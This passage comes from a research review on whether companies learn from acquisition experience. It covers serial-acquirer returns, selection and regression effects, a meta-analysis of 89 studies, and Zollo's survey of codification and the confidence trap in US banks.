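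Hayward (2002), in *When do firms learn from their acquisition experience?*, studied 214 acquisitions by 120 firms in six industries between 1990 and 1995. According to Jang and Daniliuc, he found no significant effect of the amount of experience. But acquisitions did best when the firm's earlier ones were neither very similar nor very dissimilar to them, had led to small losses, and were neither very recent nor long past.

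The result for losses fits the idea that managers examine their methods when something goes slightly wrong. After a success they may see no reason to, and after a disaster they may be busy defending themselves. The result for timing fits the idea that teams are too busy to learn when deals come close together, and that staff leave when deals are years apart. These are interpretations of a statistical pattern, however. Hayward's deal records would look much the same if companies with small losses simply became more selective.

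Hayward's finding on similarity seems to conflict with that of Haleblian and Finkelstein, who found that more similarity was better. Both could be right if most acquisitions in the earlier sample were less similar than Hayward's middle range, where a closer match helps. Hayward thought that very similar experience discourages a company from exploring, so it might miss a change in its industry. Langosch and Tumlinson credit Zollo with the related argument that varied acquisitions give a company more solutions to draw on, but the evidence for this is mixed.

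Acquisitions can also resemble each other in size. In *Transfer effects in large acquisitions*, Ellis and colleagues (2011) found that companies with more experience of small acquisitions in related businesses tended to perform worse in later large ones. A small target might have one payroll, one site and a founder who can answer most questions. A company that learned to absorb such targets in a few months could badly underestimate the work of merging with a business nearly as big as itself, even in an industry it knows well.

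Cai, Li and Zhou's *Learning-by-doing* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about both small purchases and purchases outside the acquirer's main business. Using the complete acquisition histories of the firms in their sample, they found that a firm diversifying into another industry did better if it had bought a company in that industry before, especially if the industry was more uncertain. They attributed the advantage to choosing targets with more to gain from being combined with the acquirer. The effect depended on counting small acquisitions as experience, so a study with a size cut-off, like Haleblian and Finkelstein's $10 million, may treat some experienced acquirers as beginners.

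This is less of a contradiction than it first appears, because a chemicals company buying its third hotel chain is diversifying but also buying something very like its last two targets. Cai and colleagues' result therefore supports the view that lessons transfer between similar targets, and counts against the assumption that purchases outside the main business always require new lessons. The result is harder to reconcile with the harm from small acquisitions. Companies may learn from small purchases which targets to choose in an industry, but draw the wrong lessons about how to integrate a big one. Checking this would require a study that measures selection and integration separately.

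Companies can also learn from each other's acquisitions. Beckman and Haunschild (2002), in *Network Learning*, examined companies linked through shared directors. Companies whose partners had paid a wide range of premiums, the amounts paid above a target's market value, tended to pay less for their own targets and make better-performing acquisitions. A director who has seen one company pay a 20 per cent premium and another pay 60 per cent has some basis for questioning a price, whereas one who has only seen 50 per cent may think it normal. But well-run companies may attract directors with more varied backgrounds, so the directors' experience may not have caused all of the difference.

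Some of a company's experience belongs to its managers, who can take it elsewhere. Jang and Daniliuc tested this with Australian listed companies that made acquisitions between 2006 and 2012. On its own, a company's experience made no difference to the share-price reaction. The experience of its top managers, including what they had gained at other companies, was associated with a better reaction, and company experience helped when the managers were also experienced. A count of a company's past acquisitions doesn't show what its managers learned elsewhere, or whether the people who worked on those acquisitions have left.

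### Why returns fall from one deal to the next

Management researchers mostly set out to test theories of learning, while finance researchers studied repeat acquirers to find out why acquirers' returns differ so much. In *What Do Returns to Acquiring Firms Tell Us?*, Fuller, Netter and Stegemoller (2002) studied companies that had completed at least five acquisitions within three years. They could compare purchases by the same company, so differences between good and bad companies mattered less. Acquirers' average return around the announcement was about 1.8 per cent. They did better when they bought private companies or subsidiaries than when they bought listed companies.

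This matters for measuring learning because companies may change what they buy as they grow. If a company starts with small private businesses and moves on to listed competitors, its returns will tend to fall even if it handles every acquisition equally well.

Several studies have found that returns fall from deal to deal. The most common explanation was *hubris*, meaning that a chief executive becomes overconfident after a few successful purchases and pays too much for the next target. In *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions* (2009), Aktas, de Bodt and Roll argued that falling returns do not prove hubris. In their model, returns also fall from one deal to the next when chief executives are rational and learn from experience.

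Bidding is one way this could happen. Suppose a cautious company is unsure what targets are worth, so it bids $90 million for a target worth $100 million on average. It wins one contest in five and gains $10 million each time, an average of $2 million per contest. With experience it values targets more accurately and can safely bid $96 million. It now gains only $4 million on each purchase but wins three contests in five, for an average of $2.4 million per contest. Learning has made the company better off, even though its return on each completed deal has fallen by more than half.

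*Corporate serial acquisitions*, a 2007 paper by Aktas and colleagues, tested the idea by separating chief executives likely to be overconfident from those likely to be rational. It confirmed that returns fell on average over successive deals, but returns rose for the overconfident group and fell for the rational group. This is the reverse of what the hubris explanation predicts. It makes sense if overconfident buyers pay too much at first and then pay less, while rational buyers pay too little at first and then pay more. The result depends heavily on sorting executives correctly, since deal records don't show overconfidence directly.

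*Serial acquirer bidding* (2011) revisited the question using successive acquisitions of large listed American companies. Both kinds of chief executive, on average, took account of how investors had reacted to their earlier deals and adjusted their bids. This is better evidence of learning than a trend in returns, because it shows how executives responded to feedback. But the executives were learning what investors thought of their prices, which is quite different from learning how to merge two companies.

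Returns could also fall because good targets run out. A company that starts with the most promising of ten possible targets and works down the list will do worse each time. If it also gets better at acquisitions, that will offset some of the decline, and the records will show only the net result. Controlling for industry and size does not remove this problem, because researchers cannot see how the company ranked its targets.

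Measured returns may also fall over a series of acquisitions because investors come to expect them. Suppose an acquisition would raise the acquirer's value by 2 per cent. If the company has never bought anything and the news is a complete surprise, its shares should rise by 2 per cent. If it has bought a company every six months and investors already think another such deal is 75 per cent likely, the share price already includes 1.5 points of the gain and the announcement adds only 0.5. The measured return is three-quarters lower, although the acquisition is just as good. Tunyi (2020), in *Revisiting acquirer returns*, found evidence that earlier studies had understated acquirers' gains for this reason.

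Haleblian and Finkelstein, Hayward and most finance researchers relied on announcement returns as a measure, and so assumed that investors judge acquisitions well. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020) dispute that assumption in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, a working paper revised in January 2025. If announcement returns have little relation to the value an acquisition eventually creates, the U-shape describes how investors view acquirers with different amounts of experience, and the acquirers' skill might follow a different curve.

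### Who buys again

Companies that choose to make another acquisition are not a random selection. Haleblian, Kim and Rajagopalan studied American banks from 1988 to 2001 in *The influence of acquisition experience and performance on acquisition behavior* (2006). A bank was more likely to make another acquisition if it had made more before and if its recent ones had performed well. Good recent results had a stronger effect on banks with more experience.

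This can make experience look useful when nobody has learned anything. Suppose half of all acquirers are skilled and earn an average abnormal return of 1 per cent on every deal, while the other half always lose 1 per cent. After each acquisition, 80 per cent of the skilled companies buy again but only 60 per cent of the unskilled ones do:

| Acquisition | Share of buyers who are skilled | Average return |
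|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.0% |
| Third | 64% | +0.3% |
| Sixth | 81% | +0.6% |
| Eleventh | 95% | +0.9% |

No company in this example improves, but a plot of returns against experience would still rise steadily. Such selection could therefore produce the right-hand side of the U, which Haleblian and Finkelstein attributed to experienced acquirers distinguishing between their targets.

Selection would not produce the left-hand side of the U, because it raises average returns from the start. Something else would have to cause the initial fall, possibly negative transfer. Other possible causes are investors' growing expectations and a shrinking list of good targets, since both can lower returns early in a series of acquisitions and have less effect later. Combined with selection, these two could produce a U without any learning. They explain less easily why similar targets did better,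 although buying in a familiar industry may have advantages unrelated to past acquisitions.

The comparison of first and second acquisitions has a different weakness, called regression to the mean. An unusually good result is usually due partly to luck, so the next is likely to be closer to average. Suppose results are entirely luck, and on their first acquisition the luckier half of companies average 4 points above the norm and the other half 4 points below. If 80 per cent of the lucky companies and 40 per cent of the unlucky ones buy again, the companies that buy twice will average about 1.3 points above the norm on their first acquisition and exactly the norm on their second. Their second acquisitions will look worse than their first even though no company has misapplied a lesson.

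This effect could be present in Finkelstein and Haleblian's sample of 96 organisations if the companies bought again partly because their first purchase went well. Performance dropped more from the first purchase to the second when the targets were in different industries, which is better evidence for Finkelstein and Haleblian's explanation because luck alone would not explain the difference. However, the difference could also arise if the companies with the luckiest first results were the most willing to enter new industries.

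Hutzschenreuter, Kleindienst and Schmitt (2014), in *How mindfulness and acquisition experience affect acquisition performance*, tracked successive large acquisitions by American manufacturing and mining companies between 1980 and 2003. Performance rose and fell repeatedly as companies gained experience. They argued that success makes managers less attentive, so the next acquisition suffers, and that the poor result makes them attentive again. More time between deals and larger cash reserves each improved the relation between experience and performance.

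Regression to the mean would explain some decline after a very good result and some recovery after a very bad one. It would not by itself make results overshoot the average, or make the swings fall at the same points in many companies' series. So if the waves hold up in other samples, they are not just an effect of luck. Hutzschenreuter and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured attention. They also acknowledged that earlier studies of deal records, including Hayward's and both by Haleblian and Finkelstein, had likewise inferred managers' thinking from their companies' actions.

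### Lasting differences between acquirers

Researchers can try to separate a company's consistent skill at acquisitions from improvement by comparing the company with itself over time. Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015, *Extraordinary acquirers*) gathered 12,491 acquisitions by 4,128 listed American companies between 1990 and 2011. The usual characteristics of acquirers and deals, such as size, industry and method of payment, together explained only 5 to 6 per cent of the variation in announcement returns. They then added a *firm fixed effect*, a separate constant for each company that captures how far its acquisitions tend to do better or worse than those of other companies.

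In the full sample, the company constants alone explained 46 per cent of the variation, or 19 per cent after a correction for the number of constants. But some companies appeared only once, and a constant fitted to a single acquisition explains it perfectly. Among 333 frequent acquirers with 2,611 deals, the constants explained 15 per cent before the correction and 2.6 per cent after it.

The gap between good and bad acquirers narrowed in the same way. In the full sample, where companies averaged about three acquisitions, a company at the 75th percentile had a constant 6.3 points higher than one at the 25th. Among the frequent acquirers, which averaged about eight, the gap was 3.7 points. If the constants reflected only luck, the gap should shrink by the square root of the ratio between those averages, to about 3.9 points. This comparison is rough because frequent acquirers differ from other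 companies in many ways, but it suggests that much of the apparent difference in skill is chance.

Some of the difference between companies is probably real. When Golubov and colleagues shuffled the acquisitions randomly among the companies a thousand times, the company effect typically disappeared. They also ranked acquirers by their average return over three years and followed them for the next five. Among companies that had made at least two acquisitions in those three years, the best fifth later earned an average of 1.2 per cent per deal, while the worst fifth lost 0.15 per cent. Past returns were a poor predictor of future ones for the average company, and it was mostly the best performers whose returns persisted.

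For the frequent acquirers, the difference between the best and worst fifths almost disappeared after Golubov and colleagues controlled for the kinds of companies and deals involved. The remaining difference, about a quarter of a point, was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of these companies' apparent consistency may have come from repeatedly making the kinds of deals that investors like.

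A lasting difference between companies is not evidence of learning, because a company that always earns 1 per cent has not improved. When Golubov and colleagues let each company's constant change every three, five and a half or eleven years, their model fitted only slightly better. The fit should have improved more if companies had steadily learned to make better acquisitions over those years and investors had noticed. Companies may have done most of their learning before 1990 or within their first few deals, which this test would not detect.

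The best acquirers kept doing well after their chief executive changed. Golubov and colleagues suggest that the skill may lie in a permanent acquisitions team or an established integration process, which would fit Zollo and Winter's theory. These companies' success may also come from something other than skill, such as owning a distribution network that makes any small manufacturer they buy more valuable. An early success, even a lucky one, could also put a company in a better position for its next purchase.

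Whichever of these is right, it may not apply outside the United States. *Why Are Serial Acquirers Different in the US?* (Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro, 2025) examined 49,239 acquisitions by 19,243 listed companies around the world between 2000 and 2018. Companies that had made at least two acquisitions within three years accounted for 68 per cent of the deals. Returns persisted for American repeat acquirers but not for those elsewhere, except in high technology and a few other settings, such as purchases of listed targets. Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro found little evidence that investors' expectations or managers' overconfidence explained the difference.

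One explanation they consider is selection. Acquisitions are more common in the United States, so weak acquirers may be able to keep buying there despite poor results, while only strong ones continue elsewhere. Outside the United States, they found very few repeat acquirers with persistently poor returns. If selection is the cause, a researcher could find different links between experience and performance in two countries even though companies in both learned equally well, because different kinds of companies went on to make a fifth acquisition.

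The mix of buyers also changes over time. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* describes a rising trend in returns common to all acquirers, almost exactly offset by a decline in the quality of the average buyer. In a study that pools several decades without separating the two, the benefit of buying in a later, more favourable period might look like an effect of experience.

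Arroyabe and Hussinger (2023), in *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse in corporate acquisitions*, addressed at least part of the problem with a better comparison, between companies that won and lost bids for the same target. The losers wanted to make the acquisition but did not, so their later performance gives some idea of how the winner would have done without it. They identified 303 contested acquisitions among 4,646 American acquisitions between 1980 and 2020, and followed the winners and losers for up to nine years before and after each one.

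Experienced acquirers still overpaid for contested targets, paying more than they would have for a comparable target with no other bidder. But they performed better afterwards than both inexperienced acquirers and losing bidders. Arroyabe and Hussinger mainly measured performance by a company's market value relative to its book value, over years rather than days, so this result does not depend on investors' first reaction to the announcement.

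Studying bidding contests makes the winners and losers being compared more alike, but not the experienced and inexperienced winners. Experienced winners may have been better companies before their first acquisition, and their earlier success may be why they were buying again. The study also records only whether a company had acquired before, so it cannot show whether a company's fifth acquisition went better than its second.

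## Pooled analyses of the acquisition studies

Most studies of deal records are too small to detect a weak effect of experience. If the true correlation between experience and performance were 0.03, a researcher would need about 8,700 acquisitions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A study of 300 acquisitions would find a negative correlation about three times in ten. Studies could therefore produce conflicting results even if experience helped every company by the same small amount. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the results of many studies into one estimate.

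### How pooling works

To pool the studies, meta-analysts first convert each finding into a common effect size, such as a correlation coefficient (Morris, 2023). They do this because one study may report how much the announcement return changes with each earlier acquisition, and another how much return on assets changes when the number of acquisitions doubles.

Langosch and Tumlinson used the *partial correlation*, which measures how closely experience and performance move together after allowing for a study's other variables, such as the acquirer's size. They could calculate it from a published regression:

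r = t ÷ √(t² + df)

Here t is the coefficient on experience divided by its standard error, and df is the number of acquisitions minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. If the coefficient is twice its standard error and df is 400, the partial correlation is about 0.10.

They then averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger studies. Their random-effects model assumes that the true correlation differs from study to study, so even a very large study describes only one setting and gets limited weight. The largest study in their sample covered 9,419 acquisitions and the smallest covered 24, but the largest gets only about 13 times as much weight.

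*I-squared* is the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. It is calculated from Q, the sum of the squared distances between each study's result and the average, with more weight for precise studies. If all 89 studies in the sample had the same true correlation, Q would be about 88. It was 386, so I-squared is (386 − 88) ÷ 386, or 77 per cent. Meta-analysts usually call anything above 75 per cent high.

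### The average effect of experience

The 89 studies appeared between 1980 and 2019, mostly in leading management, economics and finance journals, and covered 83,132 acquisitions. The correlation was zero or negative in 41 of the studies. The pooled average was 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.05.

Experience accounted for about 0.09 per cent of the variation in performance that the studies' other variables left unexplained (the square of the partial correlation). Even at the top of the interval, the share would be only 0.25 per cent.

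Suppose half of all acquisitions succeed, and experienced companies make half of all acquisitions. A correlation of 0.03 would then mean that 51.5 per cent of experienced companies' acquisitions succeed, against 48.5 per cent of other companies'. Langosch and Tumlinson consider even a small effect economically important, because companies spend about $4 trillion a year on acquisitions. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but no single company could see the difference in its own results, because detecting it reliably would take about 4,400 acquisitions in each group.

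Two other meta-analyses give similar results. *Meta-analyses of Post-acquisition Performance* (King, Dalton and colleagues, 2004) pooled seven studies of experience covering 1,399 acquisitions by American companies. The correlation between experience and abnormal returns on the day of the announcement was 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to distinguish 0.02 from zero or from 0.05, so the result is compatible with the later average. *A Meta‐Analytic Integration of Acquisition Performance Prediction* (King, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that experience was one of 16 significant predictors of acquisition performance, but even a very weak predictor can be significant in a large pooled sample, and the effects often varied with the measure of performance.

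Pooling reduces chance error, but it does not remove biases that the studies share. Langosch and Tumlinson think one of these biases makes experience look less useful than it is. Suppose three targets offer gains of $20 million, $40 million and $60 million before integration costs. An inexperienced company that would spend $30 million integrating each target buys only the last two, for an average gain of $50 million before those costs. An experienced company that would spend $10 million on each buys all three, for an average of $40 million. The experienced company makes more money in total, but comparing average gains per acquisition before integration costs would make experience look harmful.

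Other biases could make experience look more or less useful than it is. Able chief executives may both buy more companies and manage them better, which would exaggerate the benefit of experience. Companies that buy often may also be integrating several targets at once, which would obscure some of that benefit. Comparing each company with itself over time would reduce some of these biases, but only two of the 89 studies did so.

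Unpublished studies are probably a smaller problem. Langosch and Tumlinson calculated that it would take 147 missing studies with null results to make their average statistically insignificant. Many of the published results were also close to zero, so journals evidently did not reject all such findings.

### A check on the sample

The sample sizes in Langosch and Tumlinson's list match several of the original papers, including those by Haleblian and Finkelstein and by Hayward. But Langosch and Tumlinson list Zollo and Singh's *Deliberate learning in corporate acquisitions* (2004) as a study of 577 acquisitions across borders and many industries, while its abstract describes 228 acquisitions in American banking. They also cite it as an example of an insignificant result, but the partial correlation they report for it, −0.15, would be highly significant with 577 acquisitions.

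Correcting the sample size would change the overall average by less than 0.001. The wrong classification matters more in comparisons between groups of studies, because a study of one industry in one country has been counted as evidence about complex acquisitions.

Partial correlations can understate the benefit of experience, as the same study illustrates. Its simple correlation between experience and performance, which ignores other variables, was 0.03 in Langosch and Tumlinson's list, compared with a partial correlation of −0.15. Zollo and Singh found that codification improved performance and that experience did not. If experienced banks write more manuals, a regression that controls for the use of manuals leaves out any benefit that experience brings through them. Across the 78 studies that reported simple correlations, the average was 0.06, which is twice the average partial correlation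 but still accounts for only 0.36 per cent of the variance.

### How often experience might do harm

An average near zero could result from strong benefits in some settings and serious harm in others. Langosch and Tumlinson think settings in which experience generally harms acquirers are rare or non-existent. They divided the studies into 44 overlapping groups, and all 22 of the statistically significant averages were positive. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because the groups share studies. A group's average can also be positive even if the true effect is negative in some of its studies.

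The paper's figures allow for more harm from experience than the paper suggests. Calculated from Q and the sizes of the studies, the standard deviation of the true correlations between experience and performance is about 0.06. If these correlations follow a bell curve around 0.03, 95 per cent lie between about −0.09 and 0.15, and about three in ten are negative. Some of this spread probably comes from differences in how researchers measured performance or which variables they controlled for, so experience may do harm in a smaller share of settings. Most of the negative correlations would also be weak, since even at −0.09 experience would account for less than 1 per cent of the variance in performance.

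The pooled results therefore support the view that companies learn little from experience on average. They are also evidence that experience does not usually harm companies, though it could in a minority of settings.

The meta-analysis also can't show whether companies get worse at acquisitions before they get better. Suppose equal numbers of companies have made 0, 6 and 12 earlier acquisitions, and those with 6 earn 1.8 points less than the other two groups. The correlation between experience and performance is then zero, even though performance changes with experience. The meta-analysis includes Haleblian and Finkelstein's U-shaped result only as a single partial correlation of −0.14.

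### Share prices, accounts and managers' ratings

Langosch and Tumlinson looked for the sources of variation by pooling each kind of study separately. In the table below, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups had the same true average. The p-values are recalculated from the paper's reported test statistics because some of its printed p-values do not match them.

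| Group of studies | Number of studies | Average partial correlation | 95% interval | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-price measures | 49 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Accounting and related measures | 40 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.08 | |
| *Within accounting and related measures:* | | | | |
| Accounting ratios | 21 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Managers' self-assessments | 14 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.23 | |
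| Other measures, such as patents | 5 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.18 | |
| *All studies, by setting:* | | | | |
| Single industry | 23 | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Two related industries | 7 | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.06 | |
| Multiple industries | 59 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | |
| Domestic | 56 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Cross-border | 33 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.06 | |

The differences between share-price and accounting measures and between industry settings are significant at the 5 per cent level, but the difference between domestic and cross-border studies is not. Studies that counted only acquisitions from the previous five years have a higher average (0.05) than those that looked further back (0.02), but that difference is not significant either.

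Langosch and Tumlinson offer two explanations for the low share-price figure. Investors may fail to recognise the value of experience, or they may see something that offsets it, such as a tendency for experienced buyers to pay more. Ben-David and colleagues raised a third possibility, that announcement returns are a poor measure of success. *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (2026), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article on their research, compares these returns with several later outcomes, including changes in the acquirer's return on assets. The later outcomes correlated with one another but not with announcement returns. The share-price studies in Langosch and Tumlinson's analysis that used windows longer than 90 days also found no clear effect of experience, so a short window can't be the whole explanation.

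The higher figure for accounting and related measures depends heavily on managers' assessments of their own acquisitions. With accounting ratios alone, the average is 0.03 and the interval includes zero. The 14 studies based on self-assessments have the highest average, although they contain only about 5 per cent of the acquisitions in the accounting group. Managers are unreliable judges of their own acquisitions, and experienced managers may be more confident about how well theirs went.

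The difference between share-price and accounting measures is also sensitive to two small studies with extreme results. One, by Hutzschenreuter and colleagues, had a partial correlation of −0.48 across 65 acquisitions. The other, which used managers' ratings, had a partial correlation of 0.62 across 67 acquisitions. When Langosch and Tumlinson removed both, the averages moved to 0.02 and 0.05, and the p-value for the difference rose to 0.08.

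### Complex acquisitions

If negative transfer is common, experience should help less, or do more harm, when acquisitions are more varied. Langosch and Tumlinson found higher correlations in studies that included cross-border and cross-industry purchases, which they take as evidence that experience helps more when acquisitions are complex. A company may handle a simple purchase almost as well the first time as the tenth, because general business knowledge is enough, but it starts out worse at complex purchases and has more to learn. Langosch and Tumlinson cite research by Nembhard in which experienced textile workers learned new tasks faster than inexperienced ones, with a larger advantage on more complex tasks.

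Langosch and Tumlinson tested the idea further by combining the groups. The 24 studies that covered both cross-border and multi-industry acquisitions averaged 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the rest, but this difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The 15 that also used accounting or related measures averaged 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the other 74. Langosch and Tumlinson included the kind of measure because they thought complexity might hide the benefits of experience from investors, but acknowledged that this was speculative.

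The result for the 15 studies seems to depend on managers' ratings. Langosch and Tumlinson mark 18 studies as having all three characteristics, slightly more than the 15 they pooled. Leaving out Zollo and Singh's study of American banks, which does not belong in this group, and another study that measured innovation, 16 remain. Nine of these used managers' ratings, and their partial correlations average 0.15 if each study counts equally. The seven that used accounting ratios average 0.00. Adding the largest study in the sample, which concerned foreign acquisitions but is not marked as cross-border, raises the second average only to 0.01. These simple averages are rougher than a full meta-analysis, but they give no sign that experience helps more with complex acquisitions when researchers measure performance from the accounts.

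Comparing studies is also a poor substitute for comparing acquisitions. A multi-industry study may consist mostly of purchases within the acquirer's own industry. Langosch and Tumlinson argue that this makes the effect of complexity harder to detect, so the true effect should be larger than their estimate. That follows only if the groups of studies are otherwise alike, but companies in a single-industry sample, for example, may differ less in experience. Even if companies learn just as much from each acquisition, halving the spread of experience would roughly halve the correlation.

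The comparison between single-industry and multi-industry studies also depends on the type of correlation. When Langosch and Tumlinson used simple correlations, single-industry studies averaged 0.08 and multi-industry studies 0.05, a difference small enough to be chance. A better test would measure the complexity of each acquisition and what the buyer had done before. Cai and colleagues' result for uncertain industries came closer to such a test, but it may show only that lessons transfer between similar targets.

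### Deliberate learning compared with experience

A pooled effect of experience cannot show whether companies gain more by discussing and writing down what they learned. In *Experiential learning, M&A performance, and post-acquisition integration strategy*, Schweizer, Wang and colleagues (2022) pooled research on different ways of learning. They concluded that deliberate investment in learning, a broad category that includes writing lessons down, tended to be more effective than accumulating experience alone. Among companies with more developed learning from experience, integrating the acquired company more deeply was associated with better performance.

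Their method, meta-analytic structural equation modelling, first pools the correlation between each pair of variables and then fits a model of how the variables affect one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that performance has a correlation of 0.05 with experience and 0.20 with deliberate learning, and that the correlation between experience and deliberate learning is 0.40. If both affect performance directly, their separate effects are:

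deliberate learning: (0.20 − 0.40 × 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.40²) = 0.21

experience: (0.05 − 0.40 × 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.40²) = −0.04

In this example, experience has a weak positive correlation with performance but a slightly negative effect once the model accounts for deliberate learning. Experience might still help if it leads companies to invest in deliberate learning. It might also affect performance by changing how far companies integrate their targets, a possibility on which Schweizer and colleagues called for more research.

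The direction of each effect is an assumption of the model. The same correlations could arise if companies that do well at acquisitions can afford to hold more reviews and write more manuals. Pooling does not solve this problem, because it affects every study that records a company's learning and its results at the same time.

Even so, Schweizer and colleagues' conclusion fits Zollo and Winter's prediction that deliberate learning has an advantage over experience when events are rare and varied. It gives less direct support to the claim that codification matters more than experience, since companies can invest in learning in other ways, such as holding debriefings.

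## The survey of US banks: written tools and misplaced confidence

To separate codification from other kinds of learning, a researcher needs to know what each acquirer had written down by the time of each acquisition. Zollo collected this information in a survey of American banks in the mid-1990s, which produced the best-known evidence for codification.

### From interviews to a questionnaire

Zollo began with about a year of fieldwork, partly because hardly anyone had tried to measure such things before. His dissertation mentions 31 interviews at 13 banks, while his 2005 working paper mentions 45 decision-makers at 12. The discrepancy matters little to the results because he used the interviews mainly to design the questionnaire.

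The interviews showed that banks with similar experience handled comparable purchases very differently. Banc One converted an acquired bank's computer systems but left its managers and products in place. By 1995 it had 81 chief executives and about 400 deposit products, when 20 was considered reasonable. NationsBank centralised systems, standardised products, replaced managers more readily and ran each integration from headquarters. Banks also differed in how much they codified, or wrote down, and many fairly experienced acquirers had never developed the more advanced manuals and models. This made it possible to study codification separately from experience, although the two tended to rise together (correlation 0.46).

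In 1996 Zollo sent the questionnaire to the 250 largest bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks), which together held over 95 per cent of the industry's assets. Of these, 70 had made no acquisition since 1985, and other banks bought 16 while the survey was under way. Of the remaining 164, 51 answered. The response rate was therefore 31.1 per cent, as the dissertation reports, not 31.7 per cent, as the working paper has it. Each bank listed its acquisitions, rated how well they had gone and gave the year in which it had created each of its written tools. The respondent was usually the head of acquisitions or corporate development, or the person who coordinated integration.

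The banks that answered were larger than the rest of the 250 but about as profitable. Ten of the industry's twelve largest and most active acquirers took part, so the results mostly describe banks that made acquisitions fairly often. The survey also missed banks that had disappeared before 1996. If bad acquisitions made a bank more likely to be taken over, the missing banks would have included some of the worst acquirers.

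### Eleven written tools

The questionnaire listed eleven tools. The dissertation reports how many of the responding banks had each one, and when the first of them created it:

| Tool | Share of banks | First created |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence checklist | 92% | 1976 |
| Financial evaluation spreadsheets | 90% | 1975 |
| Systems conversion manual | 54% | 1982 |
| Products training manual | 54% | 1980 |
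| Product mapping models | 52% | 1982 |
| Branch staffing models | 50% | 1985 |
| Project management packages | 50% | 1976 |
| Systems training manual | 46% | 1982 |
| Integration manual | 42% | 1986 |
| Training and self-training packages | 42% | 1985 |
| Due diligence manual | 40% | 1986 |

In the 2005 paper, a bank's codification score is the number of these tools it had developed by the time of the deal being studied. The average score was 4.8.

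Respondents can report such a count without judging how good the tools are, but it gives a spreadsheet for valuing targets the same weight as an integration manual. It also doesn't show how long a document was, whether anyone used or revised it, or whether it gave reasons for its instructions. A project management package may contain no lessons from earlier acquisitions.

The list also omits post-mortem reports, although Zollo describes them as one of the main forms of deliberate learning. Only one bank added a tool under "other", so either few banks wrote post-mortems or respondents did not think of them as tools. The score does not cover debriefings either. It measures only codification, although the abstract of the 2009 article refers to knowledge that companies have "articulated and codified".

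The dissertation used a different score, dividing the number of tools a bank had at the time of the acquisition by the number it had when it answered the survey. A bank with two tools in both 1990 and 1996 would score 100 per cent for a 1990 acquisition, while a bank that went from six tools to eleven over the same period would score 55 per cent. The score measures how far a bank had progressed towards its own later practice, but it can rank a bank with fewer tools above one with more.

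### Codification, experience and integration

Zollo and Singh compared the effects of codification and experience on performance in a sample of 228 bank acquisitions. (Langosch and Tumlinson give a figure of 577 for this study, which matches the total number of acquisitions by the 51 banks in Zollo's dissertation.) Codification had a strong positive effect, while experience had none. Acquisitions with deeper integration performed better, and codification had a stronger effect in them. Acquisitions performed worse when the buyer replaced the target's top managers.

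Performance in the dissertation meant the change in the acquirer's return on assets (ROA) compared with other banks in its region:

change = (acquirer's ROA − regional average) three years after − (acquirer's ROA − regional average) one year before

For example, a bank that earned 1.0 per cent when its region averaged 0.9, and later 1.2 per cent when the region averaged 1.0, would score +0.1 percentage points, because its lead over the region grew from 0.1 to 0.2. The measure removes the effect of regional booms and slumps.

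Causes are hardest to trace when integration is deep, so the finding on integration fits Zollo and Winter's theory better than the idea that written tools are just a sign of good management. But a simpler explanation is that the tools had more use when integration was deep. Seven of the eleven deal with converting systems, combining products, or staffing and training the merged bank, and a systems conversion manual has no use if the acquirer leaves the target's systems alone. The result is therefore better evidence that the tools were useful than that people learned by writing them.

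The depth of integration also varied little. Respondents described 72 per cent of the acquisitions as completely integrated, the top category, so any comparison with shallower integration depends on the other 28 per cent.

An earlier version, Singh and Zollo's *The Impact of Knowledge Codification, Experience Trajectories and Integration Strategies* (1998), found less support for written tools and more for experience. Across 183 bank acquisitions, written tools helped when integration was deep, and experience helped when a bank's past acquisitions were very similar. The finding on experience agrees with Haleblian and Finkelstein's result for similar targets.

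Experience could help some banks and still have no effect on average. A bank that has bought ten healthy local rivals has made as many acquisitions as one that has bought five healthy rivals and five failing ones in other states. If only the first bank's lessons carry over to its next purchase, a simple count of acquisitions will understate what banks like the first learned. The working paper and the article aren't independent evidence, however, because both grew out of the same research on American banks.

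### The confidence trap

Banks that learn nothing from experience may still believe they have learned a great deal. Levitt and March defined superstitious learning as learning based on a mistaken link between actions and results. Zollo added a version that can arise earlier, when managers don't know what the results were.

He starts from the idea that experience can increase two things. One is competence, which he defines as understanding how decisions lead to results. The other is confidence in that competence. A company is in a confidence trap when confidence grows before or faster than competence:

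d(competence)/d(experience) < d(confidence)/d(experience)

Misplaced confidence is more likely when outcomes are ambiguous. A bank that can't tell whether its ten mergers succeeded may judge its skill by how many it has done. Its managers then put less effort into finding better methods and check less carefully whether an old method suits the next target.

Zollo calls the opposite pattern "humble learning". His example is the chipmaker Intel, which was very good at building factories. Its managers were not sure which features of a factory produced its high yields, so when they built a new one, they copied everything, down to the colour of the walls and the size of the screws.

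Competence and confidence have no common unit, so nobody can directly check whether confidence grows faster. Even if it does, this may not harm managers who were underconfident to begin with. Zollo therefore tested for two consequences of the trap. If the trap exists, banks whose managers think past acquisitions went well should do worse on the next one, and this relationship should become stronger as the banks gain experience. He had no direct measure of confidence, so he used managers' ratings of past acquisitions instead.

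### The 167 acquisitions

Of the 51 banks, Zollo dropped four with incomplete answers and 18 with too few acquisitions, which left 29 banks and 167 acquisitions. Every acquisition in the sample came after at least four others by the same bank, so the study can't show what happens over a company's first few acquisitions, the stage at which Haleblian and Finkelstein found that performance fell.

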